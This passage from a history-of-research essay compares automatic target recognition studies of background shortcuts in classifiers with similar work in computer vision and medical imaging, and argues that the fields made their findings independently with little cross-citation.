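| Classifying from the background alone | 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach | 2020, Xiao and colleagues |
| Changing the strength of a false clue in training | 2023, Li and colleagues | 2018, Zech and colleagues |
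| Pasting objects onto other backgrounds | 2023, Geng and colleagues | 2020, Xiao and colleagues |

ATR evaluators had official lists of test conditions, government examiners and sequestered images years before most researchers who worked with photographs saw a need for them. They had also thought harder about objects outside the recognizer's target library, because mistaking a bus for a tank is obviously dangerous.

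ATR researchers were later than those in other fields to run experiments on causes. For almost two decades after 2004, they knew that the ground in an image could identify the vehicle, but they rarely tested what happened when they weakened that link in training. They also lacked a second large public dataset, so they could not easily train on one and test on another, as Torralba and Efros had done. The evaluators' strengths did not make up for this, because their list of extended conditions left out the ground under the vehicle.

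There is little sign that the ATR studies influenced the later work. None of the 21 references in Torralba and Efros or the 29 in Zech and colleagues is about ATR. Xiao and colleagues cite seven works from 2007 or later as evidence that models use backgrounds, but not Schumacher and Rosenbach's earlier study.

The two groups published in different places. About two thirds of the papers in the AFRL bibliography appeared in the proceedings of SPIE, a society for optics engineers, and none appeared at the main conferences on computer vision or machine learning. Military funding did not bring the groups together either, even though the US Office of Naval Research helped pay for Torralba and Efros's study.

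Independent discovery is the better explanation for why other fields also found background shortcuts. Data from hospitals and photograph collections contained its own misleading cues, and researchers could find them without knowing anything about radar. The lack of citations does not rule out influence through a conversation or a half-remembered talk, and some ideas did spread between fields. Sandia's work on one-class learning became known outside ATR, as did the tank story, which circulated without a source. ATR researchers borrowed open-set recognition, heat maps and pretrained networks from other fields.

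The separation hurt ATR. In 2011 Torralba and Efros advised data set creators to test for bias early, "not years after the dataset has been released". ATRNet-STAR came with a test on new scenes, but Shaya ran the background-only test after the release.
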